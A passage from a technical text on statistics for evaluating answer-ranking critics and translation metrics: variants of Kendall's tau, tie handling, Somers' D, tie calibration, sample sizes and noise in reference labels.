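The bad answer raises recovery in a different way, by lowering the pool average. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 and a critic picks the one worth 0.80, the average is 0.75 and recovery is 0.05/0.15, or 33%. Adding an answer worth zero lowers the average to 0.60 and raises recovery to 0.20/0.30, or 67%, although the critic still picks the same answer. Regret is 0.10 in both cases, so reporting plain regret next to recovery shows whether an improvement comes from better picks or from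 a worse pool.

A test should still include some bad candidates. If the generator gives a nonsensical answer one time in twenty, the pools should contain such answers at about that rate, because avoiding them is part of the critic's job. The trouble comes from adding them at a rate the generator would never produce.

### Freezing the pools

The safest way to get the right mix is to draw the pools from the generator that the critic will work with, using the same instructions and sampling settings. The queries should also resemble those the system will receive. When the generator changes, the old pools may no longer represent its mistakes, so the critic needs a new test. A benchmark that mixes answers from many models can help narrow down a long list of critics, but it is a weak basis for the final choice.

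The pools should also be the size the system will use. If they aren't, tau is unlikely to show the problem. When the candidates are independent draws from one generator, any two of them are a random pair of its outputs, so the expected value of tau-a, which divides by all pairs, is the same for N = 4 and N = 64. But the top score among 64 candidates is usually more extreme than the top score among four, and a critic that is reliable for ordinary candidates can be unreliable for extreme ones. Regret measured on pools of four is therefore weak evidence of how well the critic selects from 64.

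The tester should save the candidates in each pool and their reference values before any critic scores them, and give every critic the same pools, as Singh did with the 64 proposed actions in each maze state. If each critic got fresh candidates, one might look better only because its pools happened to contain a clear winner. Using the same pools also lets the tester subtract one critic's regret from another's on each pool.

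Even when the pools are fixed, two critics' averages can cover different pools. Tau-b is undefined when a critic gives every candidate in a pool the same score, and WMT usually dropped such pools from that critic's average. Deutsch and colleagues show that this can be misleading. On the 2022 English-to-German data, the metric MaTESe had an average tau-b of 0.281 and Metric-X had 0.270. But MaTESe gives many identical scores, so its average covered only 773 source texts, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On MaTESe's 773 texts, Metric-X averaged 0.296, which is higher than MaTESe's 0.281.

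A critic's developer could exploit the practice of leaving out pools where tau-b is undefined. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores to a handful of values, its average tau-b rose by a large margin, because the texts whose translations had the closest scores became complete ties and were left out of the average. Counting each undefined tau as zero prevents this, but it penalises a critic for tying candidates that really are equal. A tester should choose a rule for such pools before scoring any critic, and report how many pools each average includes.

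## Handling repeated labels and tied scores

Two candidates in a pool can have the same reference value, the same score, or both, and the simple formula for tau doesn't cover such pairs. Coarse labels make ties unavoidable. If the only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", at least 20 of the 45 pairs in a pool of ten candidates have the same label. Even detailed labels repeat when many candidates are good. In WMT's 2022 English-to-German data, Deutsch and colleagues found that 53% of the pairs of translations of the same text had equal human scores. In three-quarters of those pairs, the raters found no errors in either translation.

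Critics differ widely in how often they give two candidates the same score. On the same data, Metric-X, which predicts quality as a decimal number, tied 0.7% of pairs, while MaTESe, which marks errors and adds up their weights, tied 71.9%. Statisticians have proposed several ways of treating ties since 1945, and the choice of method can change which of two such critics ranks higher.

### Five kinds of pairs

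Suppose six candidates have the true values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A coarse critic scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and a fine critic scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Deutsch and colleagues use this example to compare the variants of tau. Each of the 15 pairs belongs to one of five kinds:

| Kind of pair | Symbol | Coarse critic | Fine critic | Average loss in a choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
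| Concordant | C | 8 | 9 | None |
| Discordant | D | 1 | 0 | The gap in true value |
| Tied in true value only | V | 0 | 6 | None |
| Tied in score only | S | 0 | 0 | Half the gap |
| Tied in both | B | 6 | 0 | None |

The last column assumes that the system has to choose one of the two candidates and flips a coin when their scores are equal.

### The formulas

All the variants below use these five counts. In tau-c, k is the smaller of the number of distinct true values and the number of distinct scores, which is 3 for both critics.

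| Statistic | Formula | Coarse critic | Fine critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | (C − D) / (C + D + V + S + B) | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b (WMT 2021–2022) | (C − D) / √((C + D + V)(C + D + S)) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Tau-c | 2(C − D) / (N²(k − 1)/k) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma (WMT 2013) | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Somers' D (WMT 2014–2016) | (C − D) / (C + D + S) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
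| WMT 2010–2012 and 2017–2020 | (C − D − S) / (C + D + S) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy with credit for ties | (C + B) / (C + D + V + S + B) | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Tau-a, Kendall's original coefficient, divides by the total number of pairs, so every tie pulls it towards zero. The fine critic correctly orders all nine pairs whose true values differ, but its tau-a is only 0.60 because the other six pairs have equal true values.

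Kendall's 1945 version is now called tau-b. Its denominator is the geometric mean of the number of pairs whose scores differ and the number of pairs whose true values differ. Tau-b can reach 1 only if the critic ties exactly the candidates that have equal true values. The fine critic ties no candidates, so its tau-b is just below the coarse critic's.

Alan Stuart introduced tau-c in 1953 for lists with different numbers of distinct values. Deutsch and colleagues print its formula without the 2 and get 0.29 and 0.38 in this example. That must be a slip, because tau-c can't reach 1 without the 2. If the true values are 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the scores match them, there are four concordant pairs, and the printed formula gives 4 / (16 × 1/2) = 0.5. With the 2 it gives 1. The documentation of the Python library SciPy also includes the 2. The slip doesn't seem to affect the results on real data. Over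 all the English-to-German translations at once, Metric-X had a tau-a of 0.289 and a tau-c of 0.293, which could not be so close without the 2. Even the correct tau-c reaches 1 only when equal numbers of candidates share each true value, so the fine critic gets 0.75.

Leo Goodman and William Kruskal's gamma, from 1954, leaves out every tied pair, so it can easily be high even when very few pairs are counted. Suppose ten candidates have different true values, and a critic gives the best one a high score and the other nine the same low score. Gamma is 1 for this critic, tau-b is 0.45, and tau-a and Somers' D are both 0.20.

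Robert Somers published his statistic in 1962. It treats the two lists differently, so it has two versions. The version used here leaves pairs with equal true values out of the denominator but includes the other pairs with equal scores. The other version divides by C + D + V. When both are positive, tau-b is their geometric mean.

WMT's organisers arrived at several of these formulas independently. Their 2013 formula is gamma, and their 2014 one is Somers' D. The 2010 formula, which WMT brought back in 2017, counts a tied score as a mistake whenever the human scores differ. Breaking ties at random can therefore improve the result of a critic that gives many of them. When Deutsch and colleagues did this to MaTESe's scores, the 2010 statistic rose from −0.459 to about 0.15, although this added no information about the translations.

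Deutsch and colleagues propose the last formula in the table, which is the share of all pairs that the critic either orders correctly or correctly ties. They point out that gamma, Somers' D and the 2010 formula all equal 1 both for the fine critic and for a critic whose scores match the true values exactly.

### Which ties matter for the pick

The coarse critic scores 0.93 on accuracy with credit for ties, and the fine critic scores 0.60. Yet the fine critic picks the best candidate in the pool, the sixth, which is worth 2, while the coarse critic picks the fifth, which is worth 1.

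As the last column of the table of pairs shows, it makes no difference which of two equally good candidates the system takes, so it doesn't matter whether a critic gives them equal scores. Credit for ties makes sense if someone will use the scores to decide whether one translation is really better than another, which argmax selection doesn't require. That question is common in machine translation, and Deutsch and colleagues argue that the experts' ties are now reliable enough to test how well scores answer it.

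Equal scores for candidates of different value do matter, because the system then has to choose blindly. A coin flip finds the better of two candidates half the time, so it is natural to give such a pair half credit. Over the pairs whose true values differ, this defines an accuracy

p = (C + S/2) / (C + D + S)

Doubling p and subtracting 1 gives

2p − 1 = (2C + S − C − D − S) / (C + D + S) = (C − D) / (C + D + S)

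which is Somers' D. The accuracy p is the chance that the critic, with coin flips for ties, picks the better of two candidates drawn at random from those pairs. It extends the formula (1 + tau)/2 from the second section to pools with ties.

A statistic for this purpose can be checked by adding random noise to the scores, small enough to break ties without reversing the order of any two different scores. If a system already breaks ties at random, the noise doesn't change the average quality of its picks, so the statistic should also stay the same on average. Somers' D and tau-a both pass this check. For Somers' D, a pair tied in score becomes concordant or discordant with equal probability, so the expected numerator stays the same, and so does the denominator. A positive tau-b or gamma tends to fall, and the 2010 formula rises.

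The difference is large on real data. The table gives averages over source texts for four of the metrics in WMT's 2022 English-to-German data and for a constant metric that gives every translation the same score. GEMBA-GPT-4 is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade translations.

| Metric | Tied pairs | Tau-b | Somers' D | WMT 2010 formula | Accuracy with credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
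| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 | 0.384 | 0.381 | 0.325 |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.258 | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.325 |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 | 0.237 | −0.367 | 0.567 |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 | 0.171 | −0.459 | 0.582 |
| Constant | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 | −1.000 | 0.534 |

GEMBA-GPT-4 has the highest tau-b of the 18 metrics in the comparison but ranks tenth by Somers' D. Based on Somers' D, Metric-X would pick the better of two unequal translations about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for GEMBA-GPT-4. The constant metric ranks fourth by accuracy with credit for ties, ahead of Metric-X and COMET-22, even though it can't pick the better translation. Its accuracy is 0.534 because 53.4% of the pairs have equal human scores.

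Landesberg's judge, which tied about two-thirds of the pairs within a prompt, is a similar case. Its average tau-b was 0.26, but its accuracy with half credit for ties was only 55.2%, equivalent to a Somers' D of about 0.10.

Somers' D still penalizes some ties that don't change which candidate is picked. If a critic puts the best candidate first and ties all the others, every pick is perfect, but most pairs earn only half credit. Only ties for the top score affect argmax selection. To measure regret with such ties, a tester should average the true values of all the candidates that share the top score. Running the selection code once can bias the result, because many programs take the first of several tied candidates. If the pools always list the stronger model's answer first, the critic will seem to prefer that model.

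Equal reference values also don't prove that candidates are equally good. A rater with five grades has to give the same grade to answers of slightly different quality, and Somers' D then leaves out the pairs that are probably hardest to order. From 2017, WMT kept only pairs with a large difference in human ratings so it could trust their order. That is reasonable when raters are unreliable, but the remaining pairs are easier, so a critic's result on them will overstate how well it separates close candidates. Reporting the share of pairs left out lets readers judge how much this matters.

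### Binary labels

Many tests have only two labels. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and a robot reaches its goal or fails. Suppose that g of the N candidates in a pool are good. Then g(N − g) pairs have different labels, and a perfect critic without tied scores gets all of them right. Every pair has different scores, so the first factor under the square root in tau-b is the total number of pairs:

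highest tau-b = g(N − g) / √(g(N − g) × N(N − 1)/2) = √(2g(N − g) / (N(N − 1)))

This ceiling is well below 1 in all but the smallest pools, and it depends on how many candidates are good.

| Good candidates in the pool | Highest tau-b without tied scores |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.745 |
| 10 of 100 | 0.43 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.71 |
| 1 of 64 | 0.18 |

When only one of 64 candidates is correct, a tau-b of 0.18 means that the critic always ranks it first, although the same value would normally suggest a poor critic. Average tau-b can also fall when questions get harder and fewer candidates are good, even if the critic separates good candidates from bad ones as well as before.

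Somers' D has no such ceiling, since it divides by the pairs with different labels. With binary labels it is also a simple conversion of the AUC, a standard measure of classifiers. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve shows, for every possible acceptance threshold, the share of good candidates above the threshold against the share of bad ones above it. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen good candidate outscores a randomly chosen bad one, with half credit for a tie. That is exactly p, so

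Somers' D = 2 × AUC − 1

If no scores are tied, tau-b equals Somers' D multiplied by the highest tau-b that the repeated labels allow. An AUC of 0.90 gives a Somers' D of 0.80 in any pool, but it gives a tau-b of 0.60 when 5 of 10 candidates are good and 0.34 when 10 of 100 are.

Tau-b can also give the worse of two critics a higher score on the same pool. Suppose a pool has five good and five bad candidates. A yes/no critic accepts four of the good ones and one of the bad ones. Of the 25 pairs with different labels, 16 are concordant, 1 is discordant and 8 have tied scores, which gives an AUC of 0.80 and a tau-b of 0.60. A second critic gives ten different scores and ranks the candidates good, good, bad, good, good, good, followed by the other four bad ones. It orders 22 of the 25 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.88, but its tau-b is only 0.57. Its top candidate is good, whereas a random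 choice among the five candidates the yes/no critic accepts is bad 20% of the time.

For argmax selection, AUC has to come from pairs within the same pool, just as tau does.

### Pools with undefined values

Tau-b is undefined when all the candidates in a pool have the same score or the same true value, because its denominator is then zero. Pearson's r and Spearman's rho are undefined in the same two cases. Gamma is undefined more often, whenever no pair of candidates differs in both score and true value. Somers' D is undefined only if the true values are all equal. If the scores are all equal but the true values are not, its numerator is zero, so the result is zero.

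WMT drops pools where tau-b is undefined, which removed 360 more source texts from MaTESe's average than from Metric-X's. Metric-X almost never gives ties, so nearly all the texts missing from its average must have had translations with identical human scores. Most of the extra texts missing from MaTESe's average had translations that differed in quality, but MaTESe gave them all the same score.

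A developer could exploit this. Suppose a critic has a tau-b of 0.8 on one pool and −0.2 on another, which average 0.30. If the developer changes the critic to give every candidate in the second pool the same score, that pool drops out of the average, which rises to 0.80.

The two causes of an undefined value need different treatment. If the true values in a pool are all equal, every pick is equally good, so the tester should drop the pool for every critic. If only the scores are all equal, the critic has failed to distinguish candidates that differ in true value, and its tau should count as zero, the value expected from random scores. In the example, this makes the new average 0.40. The rise from 0.30 is fair because a random pick is usually better than one from a misleading order.

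Dropping pools with constant true values for every score being compared also removes most of the penalty for tying candidates that really are equal. The penalty remains when the true values differ only slightly. A zero still describes the ordering correctly in that case, and plain regret will be small because the pick is nearly as good as the best candidate. Dilanni and Deutsch also use zero when their correlation of score differences is undefined, but this rarely happens because they compute a single correlation for the whole dataset.

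Pools with almost constant true values pose a milder version of the problem. If nine of ten candidates are equally good and one is better, Somers' D for the pool depends entirely on where the critic ranks that one candidate. It can range from −1 to 1, yet the pool counts as much in the average as one with 45 informative pairs. Adding up C, D and S over all the pools and then dividing once gives every informative pair the same weight. When the pools are all the same size, this ranks critics in the same order as average tau-a, because both divide a critic's total of C − D by a number that is the same for every critic.

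Pools whose candidates all have the same true value should stay in the average for plain regret, where every pick from them has zero regret. The number of these pools is also worth reporting, because if half of all pools are like this, even a perfect critic can't improve on chance for half of the queries.

### Tie calibration

Accuracy with credit for ties has an obvious drawback in machine translation. Metrics that predict decimal numbers almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so they can't earn the credit. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a procedure called tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than some tolerance:

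1. For every pair of candidates in the same pool, compute the difference between their scores.
2. Take each of these differences in turn as the tolerance, and recompute the accuracy with all pairs within the tolerance counted as ties.
3. Keep the tolerance that gives the highest accuracy.

For the fine critic in the example, a tolerance of 1 ties each candidate with its neighbours. Three of the five new ties are correct and two replace a correct order, so accuracy rises from 9/15 to 10/15, or 0.67. With a tolerance of 5, all pairs are tied and accuracy is 6/15. The coarse critic does best with a tolerance of zero and stays at 0.93, so it is still more accurate than the fine critic after calibration.

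On the 2022 English-to-German data, calibration raised Metric-X's accuracy from 0.325 to 0.605 and put it first. MaTESe stayed at 0.582 and fell to fourth place. The constant metric stayed at 0.534 and came last.

Every calibrated metric should do at least as well as the constant one, because a large enough tolerance ties everything. The results therefore fall in a narrow range. REUSE, a metric whose average tau-b was slightly negative, also had a calibrated accuracy of 0.534, so the result no longer showed its tendency to order translations wrongly. The range was similar on the 2024 English-to-German data in the study by Dilanni and Deutsch. A scorer that gives every translation of a text the same score had a calibrated accuracy of 0.429, the best metric had 0.542, and BLEU, an old metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, had 0.431.

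A more basic problem for argmax selection is that the tolerance is part of the test, not the critic. A system that takes the highest score will act on a difference of 0.001 even if the test counted it as a tie. The system couldn't simply adopt the tolerance, because the resulting ties don't form a ranking. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a tolerance of 1, the second candidate ties with both the first and the third, but the third still beats the first.

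### Objections to tie calibration

Perrella and colleagues object that calibration favours metrics with continuous scores. A small change in the tolerance can add just a few ties to such a metric, so calibration can bring its share of ties close to that of the human scores. Metrics with only a few possible scores don't have this flexibility. In the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, about 24% of pairs had equal human scores. When Perrella and colleagues resampled the data to vary this share, the best tolerance for the metrics with few possible scores stayed at zero until the share reached 39%.

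Adding tiny random noise to the scores of GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe broke ties at random without reversing any order. When the data had few human ties, the noisy versions did significantly better than the originals. With no human ties, noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second, and the original second to last. Calibrated accuracy therefore badly fails the same noise check as before.

Deutsch and colleagues choose the tolerance on the same data they use to rank the metrics. They argue that this is fair because every metric gets the same treatment. Fitting the tolerance on held-out data avoids using the test answers, but it works only if human ties are about equally common in both sets. For BLEURT-20 on English-to-German, applying the tolerance from 2021 or 2022 to the other year's data changed accuracy by a relative 2%. The tolerance did not carry over for Chinese-to-English, where human scores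 tied on 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022. Perrella and colleagues found that the metric ranking was unstable when they varied the share of ties in the held-out data. They still prefer held-out data to the test set, but admit that neither is fair.

Another objection is that calibrated accuracy can rank a scorer highly even if it does not measure whether translations are correct. Dilanni and Deutsch tested a scorer that is given the translation but not the source text, so it can measure fluency but not correctness. It ranked 6th of 26 metrics by calibrated accuracy on the 2024 English-to-German data, but 16th by their own correlation of score differences.

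They explain the gap with artificial scorers, each of which detects one category of error perfectly and ignores the rest. Calibrated accuracy depended more on how often a category occurred (Spearman correlation 0.66) than on how serious its errors were (0.30). The correlation of differences depended more on seriousness (0.74) than on frequency (0.40). A trivial error is enough to turn a tie in the human scores into an ordered pair, which calibrated accuracy counts as much as a pair with a serious mistranslation.

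Dilanni and Deutsch also treated two further rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics. On the 2023 English-to-German data, calibrated accuracy ranked them 5th and 8th, behind several automatic metrics, while the correlation of differences ranked them 1st and 2nd. Their argument assumes that human ratings should rank highest. This is plausible, but human raters disagree with one another, and a metric trained on earlier ratings could in principle predict the reference ratings better than another person does.

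### Recent practice in machine translation

WMT adopted calibrated accuracy in 2023 and still used it in 2025 for individual translations grouped by source text. Lavie et al. (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models did well at comparing whole translation systems, but baseline metrics that use a reference translation did better on individual translations. Language models often give only a few different scores, so the problem Perrella and colleagues raised may explain part of that difference, but measuring how much would require recomputing the results with another statistic.

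WMT (2026) asks participants to predict human scores from 0 to 100, which annotators give while looking at three translations side by side. WMT promises a correlation with these scores for individual translations, but the task description does not name the statistic. IWSLT, a conference on speech translation, has kept tau-b. Its *Speech Translation Metrics track* groups translations by source and describes the result as a measure of how well a metric selects the best translation. The grouping suits that purpose, but Somers' D would suit it better than tau-b if some metrics give many ties.

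WMT has also added a task with binary labels, in which participants predict whether a translation is free of errors. WMT (2026) scores it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's r between two lists of zeros and ones. Tau-b gives the same number for two binary lists, and both are 0.60 for the yes/no critic above. The ceiling doesn't apply here because the predictions are binary too, so a perfect predictor reaches 1. The coefficient suits this task because a publisher who wants to skip human checking needs a yes or no for each translation.

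### Matching the statistic to the labels

If neither list has ties, tau-a, tau-b, tau-c, gamma and Somers' D are all equal. Otherwise, the choice among them depends on the labels and on how the scores are used.

| Labels and use | Statistic | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| All true values differ, some scores tie | Somers' D, which here equals tau-a | Ties for the top score |
| Grades or error counts, pick the best | Somers' D within each pool | Share of pairs left out because their labels are equal |
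| Good or bad, pick a good one | AUC within each pool, or Somers' D = 2 × AUC − 1 | Pools with only good or only bad candidates |
| Good or bad, accept or reject each candidate | Matthews correlation, equal to tau-b between the two binary lists | The threshold, and how common good candidates are |
| Grades, decide whether two candidates are equally good | Accuracy with credit for ties | The result of a constant critic, and how the tolerance was chosen |

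In papers, "tau" usually means tau-b, because common software computes it. SciPy's `kendalltau` function returns tau-b unless the user asks for tau-c, and it returns an undefined value when either list is constant. In R, `cor` with the Kendall option also gives tau-b, and the DescTools package has separate functions for tau-a, tau-b and tau-c. Stata's `ktau` command reports both tau-a and tau-b. SciPy's `somersd` function computes Somers' D, with the true values as the first argument and the scores as the second. Swapping them leaves out pairs with tied scores instead of pairs with equal true values, so tied scores no longer count against the critic.

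## Estimating tau: computation, sample size and noisy reference values

The direct way to compute tau is to compare every pair. This is quick for a pool of 64 candidates, which has 2,016 pairs, but slow for a single correlation over 20,000 answers, which has about 200 million. Knight's method gets the same result by sorting. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, describes how it works:

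1. Sort the candidates by true value, and put candidates with equal true values in order of score.
2. Sort the resulting list by score, using merge sort, and count how many swaps of neighbours the same sorting would take.
3. That count is the number of discordant pairs.

Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges them by repeatedly taking whichever of the two front candidates should come first. When it takes a candidate from the second half, that candidate forms a discordant pair with each candidate left in the first half, so the program adds all of those pairs to the count in one step.

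Critic X from the first section gave the five answers, listed from best to worst, scores of 7, 6, 8, 3 and 1. The halves (7, 6) and (8, 3, 1) are already in descending order. The merge puts 8 ahead of 7 and 6, which adds two to the count. No other score moves ahead of an earlier one, so there are two discordant pairs, as before.

A list of N candidates can be halved about log₂ N times, and each round of merging handles every candidate once, so the time grows as N log N. For 20,000 candidates, this is roughly 290,000 steps.

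Ties need one more count. In the sorted lists, a run of k equal values contains k(k − 1)/2 tied pairs. Adding the pairs tied in true value to those tied in score, and subtracting those tied in both, gives the number of pairs with any tie. Then

C − D = all pairs − pairs with any tie − 2D

For the coarse critic in the previous section, this is 15 − 6 − 2 = 7, which matches its 8 concordant pairs minus its 1 discordant pair.

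### How much tau varies by chance

Suppose that the scores have nothing to do with quality and that neither list has ties. Go through the pool from the best candidate to the worst. The i-th candidate forms pairs with the i − 1 candidates before it, and the number of these pairs that are discordant is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1. The counts for different candidates are independent, and each has a variance of (i² − 1)/12. Adding them up gives N(N − 1)(2N + 5)/72 for the variance of D. Since tau is 1 − 4D/(N(N − 1)),

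variance of tau = 2(2N + 5) / (9N(N − 1))

Averaging tau over M pools divides this variance by M. The table shows how many pools a tester needs for a standard error of 0.02, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.04.

| Pool size | Standard deviation of tau | Pools needed | Candidates to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 602 | 2,408 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 155 | 1,550 |
| 64 | 0.086 | 19 | 1,216 |

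The 19 large pools can give a less precise estimate of tau than the 602 small ones, because they cover only 19 queries and a real critic orders candidates better for some queries than for others. If the critic's underlying tau varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.05 with the large pools and 0.022 with the small ones.

The formula applies only when scores and true values are unrelated. For normally distributed scores and values with correlation ρ, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give the exact variance at any pool size. If τ is the expected value of tau, it is

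(2 / (N(N − 1))) × [1 − τ² + 2(N − 2)(1/9 − ((2/π) arcsin(ρ/2))²)]

With ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.31 for pools of four and 0.041 for pools of 64, so about 240 pools of four are enough. Changes that preserve order don't affect tau, and *Testing for Changes in Kendall's Tau* (2012) points out that they don't affect its variance either. The formula therefore holds even when the scores aren't normal, as long as order-preserving changes could make the scores and values jointly normal.

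Real tests can be noisier than the first formula implies. For 5,000 pools of four, it gives a 95% interval of about ±0.014. Landesberg reports an average tau of 0.26 with an interval from 0.24 to 0.28, which is wider even after allowing for rounding. The extra width probably comes partly from differences between prompts and partly from the many ties, which leave fewer informative pairs in each pool.

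### Resampling whole queries

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula. The tester draws M queries at random from the M in the test, allowing repeats, and recomputes the statistic. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The bootstrap is hardly necessary for average tau, because the standard deviation of the pools' taus divided by √M gives nearly the same standard error. It is more useful for recovery, which is a ratio of two averages.

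Each draw has to take a whole query, with all its candidates, scores and reference values. The pairs in a pool are not independent, since one badly scored candidate can put all of its pairs in the wrong order. For unrelated lists, the true variance of tau is (2N + 5)/9 times what it would be if the pairs were independent, so resampling pairs would make the standard error too small by a factor of 1.2 for pools of four and 3.8 for pools of 64. Resampling single candidates would split up the pools and add duplicates, which tie with each other. A query's pools and any repeated measurements should also stay together. In the simulator tests, Singh ran each chosen action five times, averaged the runs for each query and then resampled queries.

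An interval computed by resampling queries applies to one critic and one set of generators. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested how well such intervals hold for new generators. They split the documents and summarisation systems in three datasets in half, computed a 95% interval on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation measured on the other. For one metric, with correlations computed per document and then averaged, the interval contained that correlation 62% to 73% of the time when they resampled only documents, and 88% to 93% of the time when they resampled both documents and systems.

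This test is strict because the second correlation is noisy too. Even an exact interval for the true correlation would contain an equally noisy second estimate only about 83% of the time. But 62% to 73% is lower still, so a claim that a critic works with generators in general needs to be tested on a sample of generators. A developer who will use one fixed generator can resample only the queries.

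Training the critic adds randomness that the bootstrap does not capture. Two networks trained the same way from different random starting points can rank candidates differently. To compare training methods, a tester has to train several critics with each method. Singh reports the variation between training runs separately from the bootstrap intervals.

### Comparing two critics on the same pools

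Some pools are hard for every critic. If two critics score the same pools, subtracting one critic's tau from the other's in each pool removes much of this shared variation. If their taus are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.6 across pools, estimating the average difference to a given precision takes only 40% as many pools as a comparison on separate pools would. The tester should compute an interval for this difference, because two critics can differ reliably even if their separate intervals overlap.

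Regret works the same way, and the difference is zero when both critics pick the same candidate. Singh also used the same random numbers in the simulated runs after each pick, so luck affected all the critics alike.

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce such a difference. The program swaps the two critics' results in each pool with probability one half, then recomputes the average difference. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) uses the same kind of pairing to compare translation systems, so that each side of the shuffle keeps exactly one translation of every test sentence. In simulations by Deutsch, Dror and Roth, a permutation test that swapped the scores of individual summaries detected real differences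 more often than the matching paired bootstrap.

### Noise in the reference values

More pools don't help if the reference values are wrong. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) benchmarked language-model judges and computed ordinary 95% intervals for average quality from uncorrected judge scores. None of the intervals in 50 repetitions contained the average of the reference labels, because they allowed for the choice of prompts but not for the judge's bias. The same can happen when a tester treats a judge's scores as true values.

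Random errors in the reference values lower tau. Their size is usually expressed as reliability, the share of the variance in the reference values that comes from real differences in quality. If the errors have nothing to do with the critic, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

With a true correlation of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.7, the measured correlation is 0.75. In the normal model, where tau is (2/π) arcsin(ρ), tau falls from 0.71 to 0.54, so the critic appears to order 77% of pairs correctly when it actually orders 86% correctly. A perfect critic would have a measured tau of 0.63.

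The relevant reliability here is reliability within pools, which can be much lower than overall reliability. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variance in the reference values was between prompts and 19% was within them. If random errors in the labels of single answers made up 5% of the total variance, overall reliability would be 0.95. But those errors would make up 5/19 of the variance within prompts, so reliability there would be only 0.74.

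A tester can estimate reliability by labeling some pools twice, independently, and correlating the two sets of labels within pools. The average of k labels has a reliability of kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), where R is the reliability of a single label. The table applies this formula to the example.

| Labels per candidate | Reliability | Measured tau, true correlation 0.9 | Measured tau, perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
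| 1 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

To correct a critic's tau for noise in the labels, the tester has to convert it to a correlation with sin(π × tau / 2), divide by √reliability, and convert the result back to tau. Dividing tau directly by the highest tau that the labels allow gives 0.54 / 0.63 = 0.86 in the first row, well above the true 0.71. The conversion depends on the normal model, so the tester should report the uncorrected tau next to the corrected one.

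Random errors in the labels don't favour either of two critics, but they make the difference between them harder to detect. A second critic with a true correlation of 0.8 has a true tau of 0.59, which is 0.12 below the first. With one label per candidate, the measured gap is 0.08. A second label per candidate raises it to 0.09, which helps about as much as adding 50% more pools. Using the same labels on new queries would double the number of pools, so labelling more queries once is better if the only aim is to find the better critic. Repeated labels are worth their cost when the size of tau or regret matters.

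The critic's scores can also be noisy, and the test should include that noise because the system will act on it. On 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores for each answer from the same judge. The share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, and accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. A test should average scores only if the working system will also make the extra calls.

### Errors that the critic and the reference share

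Suppose that the critic and the reference both overrate long answers. They will then agree about long answers for the wrong reason, and tau will be too high. In the normal model, if their errors have a correlation of c,

measured correlation = ρ√R + c√((1 − ρ²)(1 − R))

Suppose a critic has a true correlation of 0.5 and a true tau of 0.33, and the reference has a reliability of 0.7. The measured tau is 0.27 if the critic's errors are independent of the reference's, and 0.46 if the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5. An error correlation of only 0.17 is enough to cancel the loss from noise.

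Shared errors can also reverse the ranking of two critics. A better critic, with a true correlation of 0.6 and independent errors, has a true tau of 0.41 but a measured tau of 0.33, so it would rank below the critic with shared errors. Averaging repeated labels from the same source doesn't solve this, because it removes only the errors that change from one label to the next.

Shared errors may explain why GPT-5.2 was far ahead in Landesberg's comparison of five judges. Landesberg and Narayan describe what appears to be the same dataset, with 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same kinds of answers, including a deliberately unhelpful one. The reference labels in that dataset come from GPT-5, an earlier model in the same family as GPT-5.2. But Landesberg's main judge was the same version of GPT-5, and its within-prompt correlation with the labels was only 0.27, much lower than it should be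 for a model judged against its own labels. Either the two datasets have different labels, or the judge and the labeller worked under very different conditions, so GPT-5.2's lead is weak evidence of shared errors.

The problem is clearer in Singh's maze experiments, where one of the critics was trained with a method from the same family as the three value networks that supplied the reference values. Singh acknowledges that this critic's low regret partly results from the shared method. A reliability check accepted only pools where the candidates' values varied more than the three networks disagreed, but networks trained alike can make the same mistake. The simpler problem avoids this weakness because a formula gives the true value.

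The best remedy is a reference that doesn't share the critic's training data, model family or method, such as human ratings, a mathematical proof checker or the outcome of an action. If it is too expensive to get independent labels for every candidate, a tester can collect them for a sample and subtract the original reference values from them. If the differences tend to be lower for candidates that the critic scores highly, the critic and the original reference probably share errors. Landesberg and Narayan similarly test whether their calibrated judge's average error is zero for each generator. It was zero for most generators, but the judge overrated the deliberately unhelpful answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They warn that a zero average can hide opposite errors, and suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately.

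### The highest of several noisy values

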